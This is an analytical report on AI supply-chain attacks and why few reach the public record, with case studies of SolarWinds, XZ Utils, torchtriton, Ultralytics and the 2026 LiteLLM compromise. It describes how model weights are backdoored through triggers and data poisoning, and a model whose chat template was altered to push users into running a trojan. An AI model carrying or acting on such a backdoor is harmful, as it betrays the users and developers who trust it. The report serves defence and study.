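# Why little evidence exists of attacks on the AI supply chain, and how to judge the risk

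## What an AI supply-chain attack is, and how one reaches the public record

The AI supply chain is everything that the maker or user of an AI system gets from others: hardware, software packages, data, trained models and hosting services. A supply-chain attack is deliberate tampering with one of these components, or with its supplier, to reach the people who use it. The method appeals to attackers because one altered component can reach thousands of organisations without the attacker having to break into each one.

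Suppose a bank builds a chatbot for its customers. The bank makes very little of the system itself. The chatbot runs on graphics processors that a factory such as TSMC's in Taiwan makes and a cloud company rents out. The bank's engineers install PyTorch, a free library for building and running models, which brings in further packages that other people maintain. They download a trained model from Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site for sharing models and datasets), and train it a little further on old customer conversations that a contractor has labelled. A build pipeline is the automated system that fetches these parts, tests the result and releases it. It picks up new versions of the parts whenever the bank updates the chatbot.

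What an attacker can tamper with depends on the supplier. A hardware attack alters the chip or the low-level software built into it. A malicious software package is a library that someone has published or altered so that installing it runs an attacker's code. The suppliers' own systems are a layer too, because whoever controls a supplier's build pipeline can release a tampered version under the supplier's real name. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes pipeline settings that would have let an outsider do this to TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch.

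An attacker can compromise a downloaded model by hiding malware in its file or by altering its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Weights make up most of the file, but it may also contain loading instructions and other extras. In the widely used Pickle format, opening the file can run code, so a model with sound weights can still carry ordinary malware. An attacker can also alter the weights without adding malware, usually to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In a well-known experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model read road signs correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can create a backdoor by editing the weights directly or by placing material in the training data, which is called data poisoning.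 The training data is therefore a separate layer of the supply chain.

Published taxonomies divide the chain differently. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divide it into models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by a London innovation company and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes layers for deployment and user interfaces. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of threat in four groups, and separates flaws in file formats from tampering with weights or training data. This last distinction matters most for counting attacks, because a tally of "malicious models" that ignores it may include hundreds of infected files but no models whose behaviour anyone changed.

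### Incidents, vulnerabilities, demonstrations and exposures

An incident is an attack or unauthorised change that happened outside a laboratory demonstration, whether or not anyone noticed it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and most lists of vulnerabilities don't show whether anyone has used them. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out to show that it works.

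There are many demonstrations of poisoning open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make such a model reliably write code that an attacker could take over. This is good evidence that the attack is cheap, but not that anyone has used it against a victim.

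Exposure is harder to establish. It means evidence that an organisation ran a compromised component or had secrets taken, without proof that the attacker then used them. It can be unclear even what counts as running a component. *Preflight* (2026), which tests a tool for checking packages before use, put the same tampered version of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, into two programs. The tool judged one program clean and the other malicious, presumably because only one of them triggered the hidden code. Download counts are an even cruder measure and can't be read as numbers of victims. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, whose loading script led to a password-stealing program, showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that the number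 was artificially inflated to make the page look trustworthy.

Lists of AI supply-chain attacks routinely mix these categories. Plexal and GCSCC give five "notable examples of attacks" at various layers of the AI supply chain.

The hardware example is a virus at TSMC in 2018, which the white paper describes as a ransomware attack through a third-party IT provider's software updates. TSMC (2018) instead blamed a "misoperation" by staff while they installed software for a new tool, which spread the virus once they connected the tool to the network. Its annual report added that the new equipment had arrived with malicious software the company did not know about, and put the loss at US$85 million. The infection did come in through a supplier, but on TSMC's account it compromised no data, and it looks much more like an expensive accident than an attempt to reach the people who use TSMC's chips.

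SolarWinds, the second example, was a supply-chain attack in 2020. Intruders put malicious code into an update of software that many governments and companies used, but the software was not an AI component. The fourth example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The white paper gives no indication that anyone put anything malicious into the model.

The fifth example is a vulnerability that later accounts turned into an incident. It concerns mcp-remote, a small program that lets AI applications such as Claude Desktop connect to tools on remote servers. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), the original account by the security company that found the flaw, explains that a hostile server could send the program a crafted web address and so run commands on the user's computer. JFrog demonstrated this by making a Windows machine open its calculator. The program's maintainer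 fixed the flaw in the next version, and JFrog mentions no victims. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, a series that promotes Docker's own rival product, then retold the finding as a supply-chain attack that "Compromised 437,000 Environments", although its own text shows that 437,000 is the number of times the package had been downloaded. Plexal and GCSCC cite Docker but say that someone compromised the package and republished it with malicious files, which JFrog does not report.

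Of the five examples, only the third is clearly an attack on the supply chain of AI software. It is torchtriton, a malicious package that posed as a part of PyTorch in late 2022. Plexal and GCSCC meant the list to illustrate their layers, so a reader who took it as a count of attacks would get five times the number of clear cases. The white paper's three longer case studies, on data backdoors, model poisoning and compromised interfaces, are introduced as real-world incidents but describe attack patterns with no named victim or date.

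### The steps from attack to record

Lists with loose criteria overcount attacks, but real attacks also go uncounted because several things must happen before one enters the count. The attack must leave a trace. People must then notice a problem, recognise it as tampering and report it publicly, and whoever maintains an incident database must classify it as AI-related.

Evidence of an attack can disappear quickly. *Preflight* tested its tool on four real package incidents but had to leave out torchtriton, because the exact malicious file could no longer be identified with confidence. Torchtriton is one of the best-known cases in the field, so evidence is probably even less likely to survive from an attack on a mid-sized company that deletes its logs after ninety days.

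To notice an attack, an organisation has to know what software it runs. If the bank has no list of the packages inside its chatbot, it won't know that an announcement about a bad package applies to it. Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of their workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations filled in the survey before the workshop, so the figure corresponds to 14 people, and some respondents shared an employer. Even a random sample of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 55% to 91%. This sample was not random, since the respondents came from organisations with an interest in the subject, such as Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems. They probably know their suppliers better than most firms do, which would mean visibility is worse elsewhere, though people who worry about a problem may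 also rate themselves more harshly. I take the figure as a sign that poor visibility is common even among specialists, but not as an estimate of how common it is.

An attack must also be recognised as one, which is hardest when the target is a model's weights. Stolen passwords point to a thief, but a model that behaves oddly may just be a poor model. In research on detecting backdoors published in February 2026, Microsoft noted that harmless failures in a model's production can lead to the same backdoor-like behaviour as malice. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) goes further, saying that nobody yet has tools that reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models. Semgrep sells security software and has something to gain from alarm, but here it is admitting that such tools are lacking rather than promoting a product as the solution.

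The last two steps have less to do with technology. A company that finds a tampered component may fix it and keep quiet because it is worried about legal risk, its customers and perhaps its share price. If it does disclose the incident, it may announce a theft of credentials without mentioning that the attackers got in through an AI package. The incident is then recorded as an ordinary data breach, and a search for AI incidents will miss it.

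Call the chance that an attack gets through all of this the recording probability, q. It is a product of conditional chances, each one taken only among the attacks that survived the step before:

q = P(leaves a trace) × P(noticed, given a trace) × P(recognised as tampering, given noticed) × P(made public, given recognised) × P(filed as AI-related, given made public)

Suppose, generously, that every attack leaves a trace, so that the first factor is 1. Suppose further that someone notices half of them, that someone recognises half of those as tampering, that victims or researchers make 40% of the recognised cases public, and that databases file half of the public cases under AI. Then

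q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05

and the record holds one attack in twenty. These numbers are invented. They do show that no single step has to be disastrous for the product to be small: every factor here is 40% or better, and 95% of the attacks are still missing at the end.

q describes only the attacks that drop out. It does not correct for false entries such as the mcp-remote story, which can make a published count too high even as missing attacks make it too low. No single q fits the whole supply chain, because scanners can find a malicious package on a public registry, while a backdoor in weights might never do anything visible. A small q also does not by itself imply a large number of hidden attacks, because there may have been no attacks at all.

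### What the record holds at each layer

The record is long for software packages. *eDySec* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, cites a count by the security company Sonatype of more than 845,000 malicious packages. That count covers all software, and the number related to AI is unknown but surely much smaller. But AI developers use the same registries as everyone else, and the incidents that *Preflight* examined include ones involving LiteLLM and Ultralytics, a popular package for image-recognition models.

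Malicious model files have also been found, though counts vary widely. Smith and Ingram cite more than 100 discovered on Hugging Face in early 2024, and more found a year later that used the same weakness in Pickle. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models. In November 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* that a researcher named Düzgün had examined 3.27 million public repositories and identified five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. These figures don't show a trend, because the searches looked for different things. Düzgün's concerned a newer technique. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers attached a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights, which they had no need to change. They also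 changed the file's chat template, the text that frames each conversation, so that the model began every answer with a command to extract and run the program. The user still had to run the command.

The public record contains much less about hardware and training data. The TSMC virus is the only hardware event on the Oxford list, and the literature on poisoned data consists mostly of experiments like the one with the stop sign.

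There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a model that others then used. The 2026 sources that come closest to testing this claim cover Chinese open-weight models, which have drawn the most suspicion and in which many people would like to find a backdoor. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, wrote in July that the fear of hidden backdoors in them "has never been established with any solid evidence". Viola Zhou of the magazine Rest of World came to the same view in August, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Neither covers models from elsewhere, or the many thousands of modified copies that private users upload to hubs. Fox News covered one unconfirmed claim, a report that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for users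 in the United States, and quoted an outside expert, Olejnik, who thought the published evidence insufficient "to verify the causal claims".

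## Late and accidental discovery in SolarWinds, PyTorch and XZ Utils

If no one has confirmed a backdoor in a widely used model, either nobody has planted one or nobody has found it yet. Attacks on ordinary software show how long an attack can go undetected, because investigators have reconstructed the timelines of several almost to the day. The attacks on SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two of the best documented, did not target AI components, but two others hit PyTorch and Ultralytics, libraries that AI developers use every day. This section compares the attacks by discovery delay, the time between an attack and the moment someone recognises it.

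### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers got into Orion's build pipeline and installed a tool that added malicious code, known as SUNBURST, to new versions during assembly. SUNBURST was a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, rather than hidden behaviour in a model. The attackers left Orion's source code alone, so a programmer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong, and customers got the infected update from SolarWinds itself.

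SolarWinds published its first timeline of the attack in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* in January 2021. The timeline began with suspicious activity in September 2019. In October 2019 the attackers made a trial change to Orion to see whether they could insert code. They began inserting SUNBURST on 20 February 2020, and it went out in releases between March and June. They removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June, before anyone there had noticed it. The company learned of the attack on 12 December 2020.

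In May 2021 SolarWinds revised its timeline, saying the attackers had been in its systems since about January 2019, at least nine months before the October trial. After five months of work with outside investigators, the company still didn't know exactly when or how the attackers had got in.

There may have been chances to find SUNBURST earlier. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it believed might be related to the malware. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two security companies, but none of them found the cause. If SUNBURST was the cause, all four had investigated its effects without recognising the tampering.

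FireEye, a security company that ran Orion, found the malicious code while investigating a break-in on its own network. The attackers had been there for "several months", according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, and were active for only a few hours at a time. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* reports that the alert initially had a severity of zero. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). FireEye investigated anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

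More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case. The company announced its own breach on 8 December without knowing how the attackers had first got in. Its investigators took the Orion software apart only after exhausting nearly every other lead. They went through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next day.

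US senator Mark Warner said that the intrusion would still have been undetected without FireEye, according to The Record. Nobody can test that, but the failed customer investigation supports it, if that investigation did concern SUNBURST. Mandia also testified that the other victims had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner told them. It was partly luck that the attackers broke into a company that investigates break-ins. They also kept their number of targets small, which left fewer people in a position to notice anything. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

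### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include, and Linux runs most of the servers on which people train and use AI models. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils. The attacker gained access by becoming its co-maintainer.

A user called Jia Tan had been contributing since at least late 2021, according to The Intercept (2024). In 2022 Jia Tan submitted a change to the project's mailing list. Almost immediately a newcomer to the list called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was updating the software too slowly. Dennis Ens and several other newcomers joined in, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes Tan, Ens and Kumar as three identities that pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin answered that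 his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role.

Google researcher Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, on research!rsc, shows how Jia Tan's role in the project grew. By September 2022 Jia Tan was telling the mailing list what the next release would contain. In November Collin listed himself and Jia Tan as maintainers in the project's documentation, and on 30 December Jia Tan added code directly to the project. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the malicious release, version 5.6.0, to late February 2024, about fourteen months later, and version 5.6.1 to 9 March. Collin, whose username is Larhzu, confirmed on his site that Jia Tan had created and signed the release files for both versions.

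The malicious code in XZ Utils was hard to find by reading the source. Most of it sat in the public repository inside compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, so the source code alone looked harmless. When someone built the package for certain Linux systems, a script extracted the hidden code and put it into a library called liblzma. Debian and several other Linux distributions indirectly load that library into the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The code then took over a function involved in checking login keys. It stayed inactive under conditions typical of an investigation, such as when it detected some debugging tools.

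Andres Freund, who found the XZ Utils backdoor, wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher". Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. He measured a failed login at 0.3 seconds without the malicious library and 0.8 seconds with it, and traced the delay to the hidden code's slow search through tables in the computer's memory. At first he suspected a problem in Debian's own package. He published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

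The attacker had tried to avoid detection. Version 5.6.1 contained changes meant to get rid of the valgrind errors, but logins stayed slow. Without that half-second delay, the malicious code might have gone out with the next stable versions of the large Linux distributions. Freund noted that so far mostly pre-release versions had included it. XZ Utils shows that even a patient, skilled attacker can be caught early. But a performance problem exposed the attack, and by then the attacker partly controlled the safeguards that should have stopped it, such as code review and signed releases.

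### PyTorch, December 2022

The attack on PyTorch used dependency confusion, a technique that exploits how an installer chooses between two packages with the same name. It didn't require a break-in or years of preparation.

PyTorch publishes test versions, known as nightly builds, for people who want the newest features. In 2022 these needed a helper package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own download site. Most other Python packages come from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can register an unused name. An attacker registered the name torchtriton there and uploaded a different package under it. When a user installed a nightly build on Linux, the installer, pip, found torchtriton on both sites and gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the attacker's package. The user had followed the normal procedure and had no reason to suspect anything.

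The package contained a program that ran when a user's code loaded triton, which PyTorch does not do by default. According to PyTorch, the program collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It also took everything in the folder that holds SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, skipping large ones. It sent all this out through encrypted queries to DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.

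Anyone who installed a nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December may have received the package. The PyTorch team learned of it at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. The team's post-mortem does not explain who noticed the package or what revealed it, so we can measure the delay but learn little about how people find such attacks. The post-mortem also does not give the number of victims.

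According to the cloud security company Wiz (2022), the person who uploaded the package claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. No outsider can verify the deletion, and copying people's private keys goes far beyond what a harmless demonstration would need. But if the claim is true, the five-day delay may be weak evidence of how long criminals would go undetected, because someone who expects to own up has less reason to hide. The stolen data went to a domain with a conspicuous name, "h4ck".

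### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes an image-recognition package with about 60 million downloads. Its build pipeline ran on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to an open project. One of the project's automated jobs processed these proposals with access to the project's secrets. The job inserted the name of the proposer's branch (their working copy of the code) directly into a command.

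On 4 December 2024 an account called openimbot submitted two proposals from branches whose names were commands. The job ran the commands, which fetched a script that stole access tokens and put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded parts that the pipeline reuses. The build of the next release, version 8.3.41, used the altered files. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that another account began experimenting with the attack at 22:28 UTC on 3 December. It adds that a researcher, Adnan Khan, had reported a flaw of this type in August. Ultralytics fixed that flaw the same day but reintroduced it ten days later.

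PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the infected release's publication records correctly showed it coming from Ultralytics' normal pipeline. The records could not show that someone had tampered with the pipeline, but investigators later knew from them to examine the source code and build process rather than look for a stolen password.

The attacker had used this access to install XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, on other people's computers. A miner earns money only while it keeps the processor busy, so it can't earn much without being noticeable. Many Ultralytics users worked on Google Colab, a service that lends out computers for AI experiments and automatically looks for abuse such as mining. Version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC. At 23:46 a user complained that Colab had blocked their account for mining, and at 05:34 the next morning another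 user reported that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* identifies this second user as "metrizable".

After recognising the attack, Ultralytics released version 8.3.42 as a safe replacement, but it contained the same malicious code because the maintainers had not found the source of the problem, as ReversingLabs points out. Two days later the attacker uploaded two more versions directly, using a PyPI access token that the project had not revoked.

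One of these, 8.3.45, sent the user's environment variables to a web page that anyone with the address could read. It contained no miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the page for Linux machines had reached its limit of 100 messages in 43 seconds. Each run sent two messages, so the page recorded about 50 runs, from only 24 internet addresses, and nothing after that. Khan publicly warned about the version a little over two hours after its release, which was faster than anyone recognised the miner, although this version was quieter. But by then many people were watching every new Ultralytics release, and they would not have watched an unknown package so closely.

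TechTarget's headline calls the Ultralytics model compromised, but Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had tampered with a model. The changes were all in the package's code. A count of attacks on models based on headlines would wrongly include this one.

### Discovery delays, and why noisy attacks dominate the record

The delay depends on the starting point. The table measures it from when the tampering began and, in the last column, from the attacker's first known step.

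| Case | Tampering began | Someone recognised it | Discovery delay | Delay from the first known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 20 February 2020 | by 12 December 2020 | 296 days | about 23 months or more |
| XZ Utils | late February 2024 | by 29 March 2024 | about 5 weeks | more than 2 years |
| PyTorch nightly | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | about 5 days | unknown |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 4 December 2024, 20:51 UTC | 5 December 2024, 05:34 UTC | 8 hours 43 minutes | about 31 hours |

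SolarWinds and Ultralytics are the most useful pair to compare because in both cases the attackers poisoned the build process and left the source code clean. Yet SolarWinds took roughly 800 times as long to discover. The payload explains part of this, since a spy tool that contacts few victims attracts less attention than a cryptocurrency miner on thousands of machines. Another part is probably that Ultralytics is open source, so Metrizable could compare the package with its source code, which Orion's customers could not do. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

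Still, we can at least conclude that noisy or careless attacks are over-represented among the attacks that people find. Suppose 100 attacks take place, half noisy and half quiet, and defenders find 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They find 45 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones. Anyone studying those 50 cases would conclude that 90% of attacks are noisy, when the true share is 50%, and would not know about the 45 undetected quiet attacks. These percentages are invented, but the bias appears whenever quiet attacks are harder to find.

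A backdoor in an AI model's weights gives off few of the signals that exposed these attacks. A model does the same amount of arithmetic with altered weights as with unaltered ones, so the backdoor doesn't slow logins or increase the load on the processor. Altered weights also don't need to contact the attacker's server.

We can't tell from these four delays how long a typical attack stays hidden, because the table includes only attacks that someone has found. Even 296 days is therefore not an upper limit, and an average of the four would be too low by an unknown amount. Recent attacks are especially likely to be missing from the table, and any estimate based on a count has to correct for this. If someone had tampered with a model in mid-March 2026 and discovery took as long as it did at SolarWinds, nobody would find the attack until January 2027.

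## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026 and their unnamed victims

An attack can be discovered quickly and still leave an incomplete record. When attackers tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026, a user recognised the attack within about an hour, and PyPI blocked the infected versions the same day. But security companies didn't publish estimates of how many organisations had lost secrets in the wider campaign until August, and only a handful of those organisations have said anything in public.

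LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Developers either build it into their program as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that receives all of an organisation's requests and forwards each one to the right model. The gateway needs a key to the organisation's account with every provider, which makes it an attractive target. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords, quotes a description of such a gateway as "a vault of other people's keys". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

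### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Trivy's code repository had a minor breach in late February and that only some of the credentials were replaced afterwards. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP exploited this to take over one of the project's automated accounts.

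The group then changed 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label that pipelines use to fetch a particular version of the code, and whoever controls the repository can point it at different code. Pipelines set to use an old, trusted version therefore fetched the attackers' code. It stole secrets and then let the real scan run, so the results looked normal. A later variant deleted itself when it finished.

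LiteLLM's build pipeline used the scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses that together let Trivy steal their project's publishing credentials. The pipeline did not require a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps ran in the same environment, and that environment held the PyPI publishing credentials as permanent passwords. Trivy could therefore read the credentials, although a scanner does not need them.

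TeamPCP used the credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, so developers who used only the library could install it without harm. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, whatever program it runs. Both versions looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers.

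### Two and a half hours, and a bug in the malware

Accounts of how long the versions were available differ by a factor of more than four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by an AI company that had installed the package, gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, ending at roughly 13:38.

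PyPI is the best source, because it imposed the quarantine. It reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and that a user first warned it 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from the upload at 10:39, the warning came at 11:58 and the quarantine at 13:11. The warning time matches the investigation log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), which shows that its engineer downloaded the infected file from PyPI at 11:58, to make sure it was still there, and emailed PyPI the same minute. So the 40-minute figure is wrong, and FutureSearch's own log contradicts its figure of 46 minutes. Snyk's figure was about half an hour too high.

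Some sources kept using the shorter figure after PyPI published its report on 2 April. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* gave 40 minutes in its coverage of the August findings, as did GitGuardian. The error also lowers the download count. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period, so the shorter window leaves out about 60% of them.

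These downloads show how easily people could receive the malware, though they are not a count of victims. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% would have accepted the infected versions, so people who installed them could have received the malware without ever having heard of LiteLLM.

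FutureSearch's engineer received 1.82.8 this way at 10:58, six minutes after it appeared, when a plugin in the engineer's code editor downloaded it. The laptop was soon running 11,000 Python processes, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. By mistake, the attackers had written a startup file that launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine froze.

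The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, what had happened. It first said that the suspicious commands were not malware and blamed a runaway process, possibly one of its own. The engineer kept asking, and Claude Code found the malicious file at 11:40. The tampering nearly went unrecognised, even though the machine had visibly crashed.

The bug clearly led to the first report, but Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* probably goes too far in claiming that with better code the attackers would have gone unnoticed and would still be stealing secrets. PyPI received 13 reports from users and doesn't say how many of them had seen a crash. Three days later, TeamPCP put similar malware into the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the published accounts mention no crash. People were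 already on the alert, though, so the Telnyx case is imperfect evidence of how quickly someone would have noticed a quieter LiteLLM attack.

Someone also tried to suppress the news. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports, in updates from the day, that hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem and that the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account. The attempt came too late, because the engineer had already published a warning and shared it on Reddit.

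### Sixteen claimed victims and 2,488 exposed organisations

In spring the public knew of very few victims. The best-known was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion whose business includes labelling data for AI companies. It confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. According to reports summarised in Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, the intruders took about four terabytes of data, including source code and the personal data of more than 40,000 contractors. Meta paused a large data contract with Mercor.

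Mercor is part of the AI supply chain. Hudson Rock, a company that sells intelligence about stolen credentials, believes the attackers obtained keys to Mercor's data pipelines. Depending on what the keys allow, an intruder might be able to poison training data as well as steal it, but none of the accounts report any poisoning.

The other number from spring, a total of 16 victims, came from the criminals. It appeared on a page that Unit 42 reproduced from the leak site of CipherForce, a ransomware group that had joined forces with TeamPCP. Extortionists use leak sites to threaten to publish stolen files. CipherForce listed 11 companies there as published and said it publishes those that refuse to pay, so a victim that paid quickly might never be named.

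Far larger numbers followed in August. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files. Many were dumps, which are copies of the settings and secrets on a build machine while it was working. Hudson Rock traced 118,829 dumps to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung and Siemens. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a second security company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500.

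CloudSEK and Hudson Rock probably analysed the same stolen material, so their figures are not fully independent. CloudSEK worked from about 434,000 stolen files, almost exactly the number in Hudson Rock's archive. Better support comes from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said he had confirmed with several victim organisations that the data was genuine.

Dividing the spring number by the August one gives

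16 / 2,488 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

For several reasons, the 0.6% figure, or about one in 155, is not the share of victims that ever become publicly known.

The 2,488 cases are exposures, not proven breaches, as CloudSEK stressed about its own count. A company that replaced its keys in time may have had no breach to announce. But Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that Wiz saw attackers use stolen secrets to explore victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within 24 hours. Nobody has published how many of the 2,488 this happened to.

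The claims about the 16 companies come from extortionists, who gain from looking successful. Some of the companies may have been victims of CipherForce's other attacks, unrelated to Trivy or LiteLLM. Criminals naming a company also doesn't count as the company disclosing an attack.

The August figures also come from businesses with something to sell. Hudson Rock loaded the archive into its commercial platform and invited companies to ask what it held about them. This gives Hudson Rock a reason to prefer a high count, though it doesn't make the count wrong. Victims may also have informed customers or regulators in private. Hudson Rock alone says it privately notified more than 250 organisations, about a tenth of its list, so many of them know about their exposure even though the public has heard nothing from them.

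These problems bias the 0.6% figure in different directions. The true disclosure rate is higher if few exposures became breaches, and lower if few of the 16 came forward themselves.

Many of these organisations may not have been victims of the LiteLLM attack at all. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by another security vendor, found that 95% of the affected organisations had lost data before the first malicious LiteLLM version appeared. The archive covers five days of theft, and the LiteLLM attack came at the end. If SOCRadar is right, only about 125 organisations were first exposed on or after the morning of 24 March. Most of the others presumably lost their secrets through Trivy, a general security tool that many of them would have used on software with no connection to AI.

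The Cisco dump that Hudson Rock itself published fits this, because it shows the path of the compromised Trivy component. The "largest AI supply chain breach" in its headline may therefore be mostly a breach of ordinary software pipelines, described as an AI breach because of LiteLLM's name. However, an organisation exposed through Trivy could also have been hit through LiteLLM, so LiteLLM may have had more than 125 victims.

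### The victims that have come forward

The number of organisations that have made their own statements is a better numerator than the attackers' 16. Hudson Rock's follow-up describes six prominent victims, but only three, including the European Commission, are backed by an official statement. FutureSearch and LiteLLM also count, because both published accounts of how the campaign reached them.

| Organisation | What is public | Source of the claim |
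|---|---|---|
| Mercor | The LiteLLM attack affected it | its own statement |
| European Commission | An incident in the cloud systems behind europa.eu | CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team |
| Telnyx | Attackers published two malicious versions of its package; it says customer data was safe | its own statement |
| FutureSearch | Infected laptop, minimal damage | its own statement |
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials | its own statement |
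| Cisco | Theft of source code through Trivy | press reports |
| S&P Global | Theft of 250 gigabytes | attackers' leak site |
| Guesty | Theft of 700 gigabytes | attackers' leak site |

That makes five public confirmations, not counting the makers of the compromised security scanners, though there may be others that attracted no coverage. Five out of 2,488 is 0.2%. But only Mercor and FutureSearch say the attackers got in through LiteLLM, and two out of SOCRadar's roughly 125 would be 1.6%. Changing the definition changes the result eightfold, so neither percentage is a sound basis for conclusions. The numbers do support the weaker claim that hundreds of organisations have learned that criminals held their secrets, and very few have said so publicly.

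### Why many victims cannot know

Silence only partly explains why victims remain unnamed, because some organisations don't know they are in the archive. The environment variables on a build machine often include an employee's email address or the name of the company's server, which an analyst can use to identify the machine's owner. But Hudson Rock found many dumps that contained apparently valid secrets but no email address, company domain or internal server name. A database password alone doesn't identify the database's owner. An analyst could try to log in to find out, but doing so without the owner's permission would usually be a crime.

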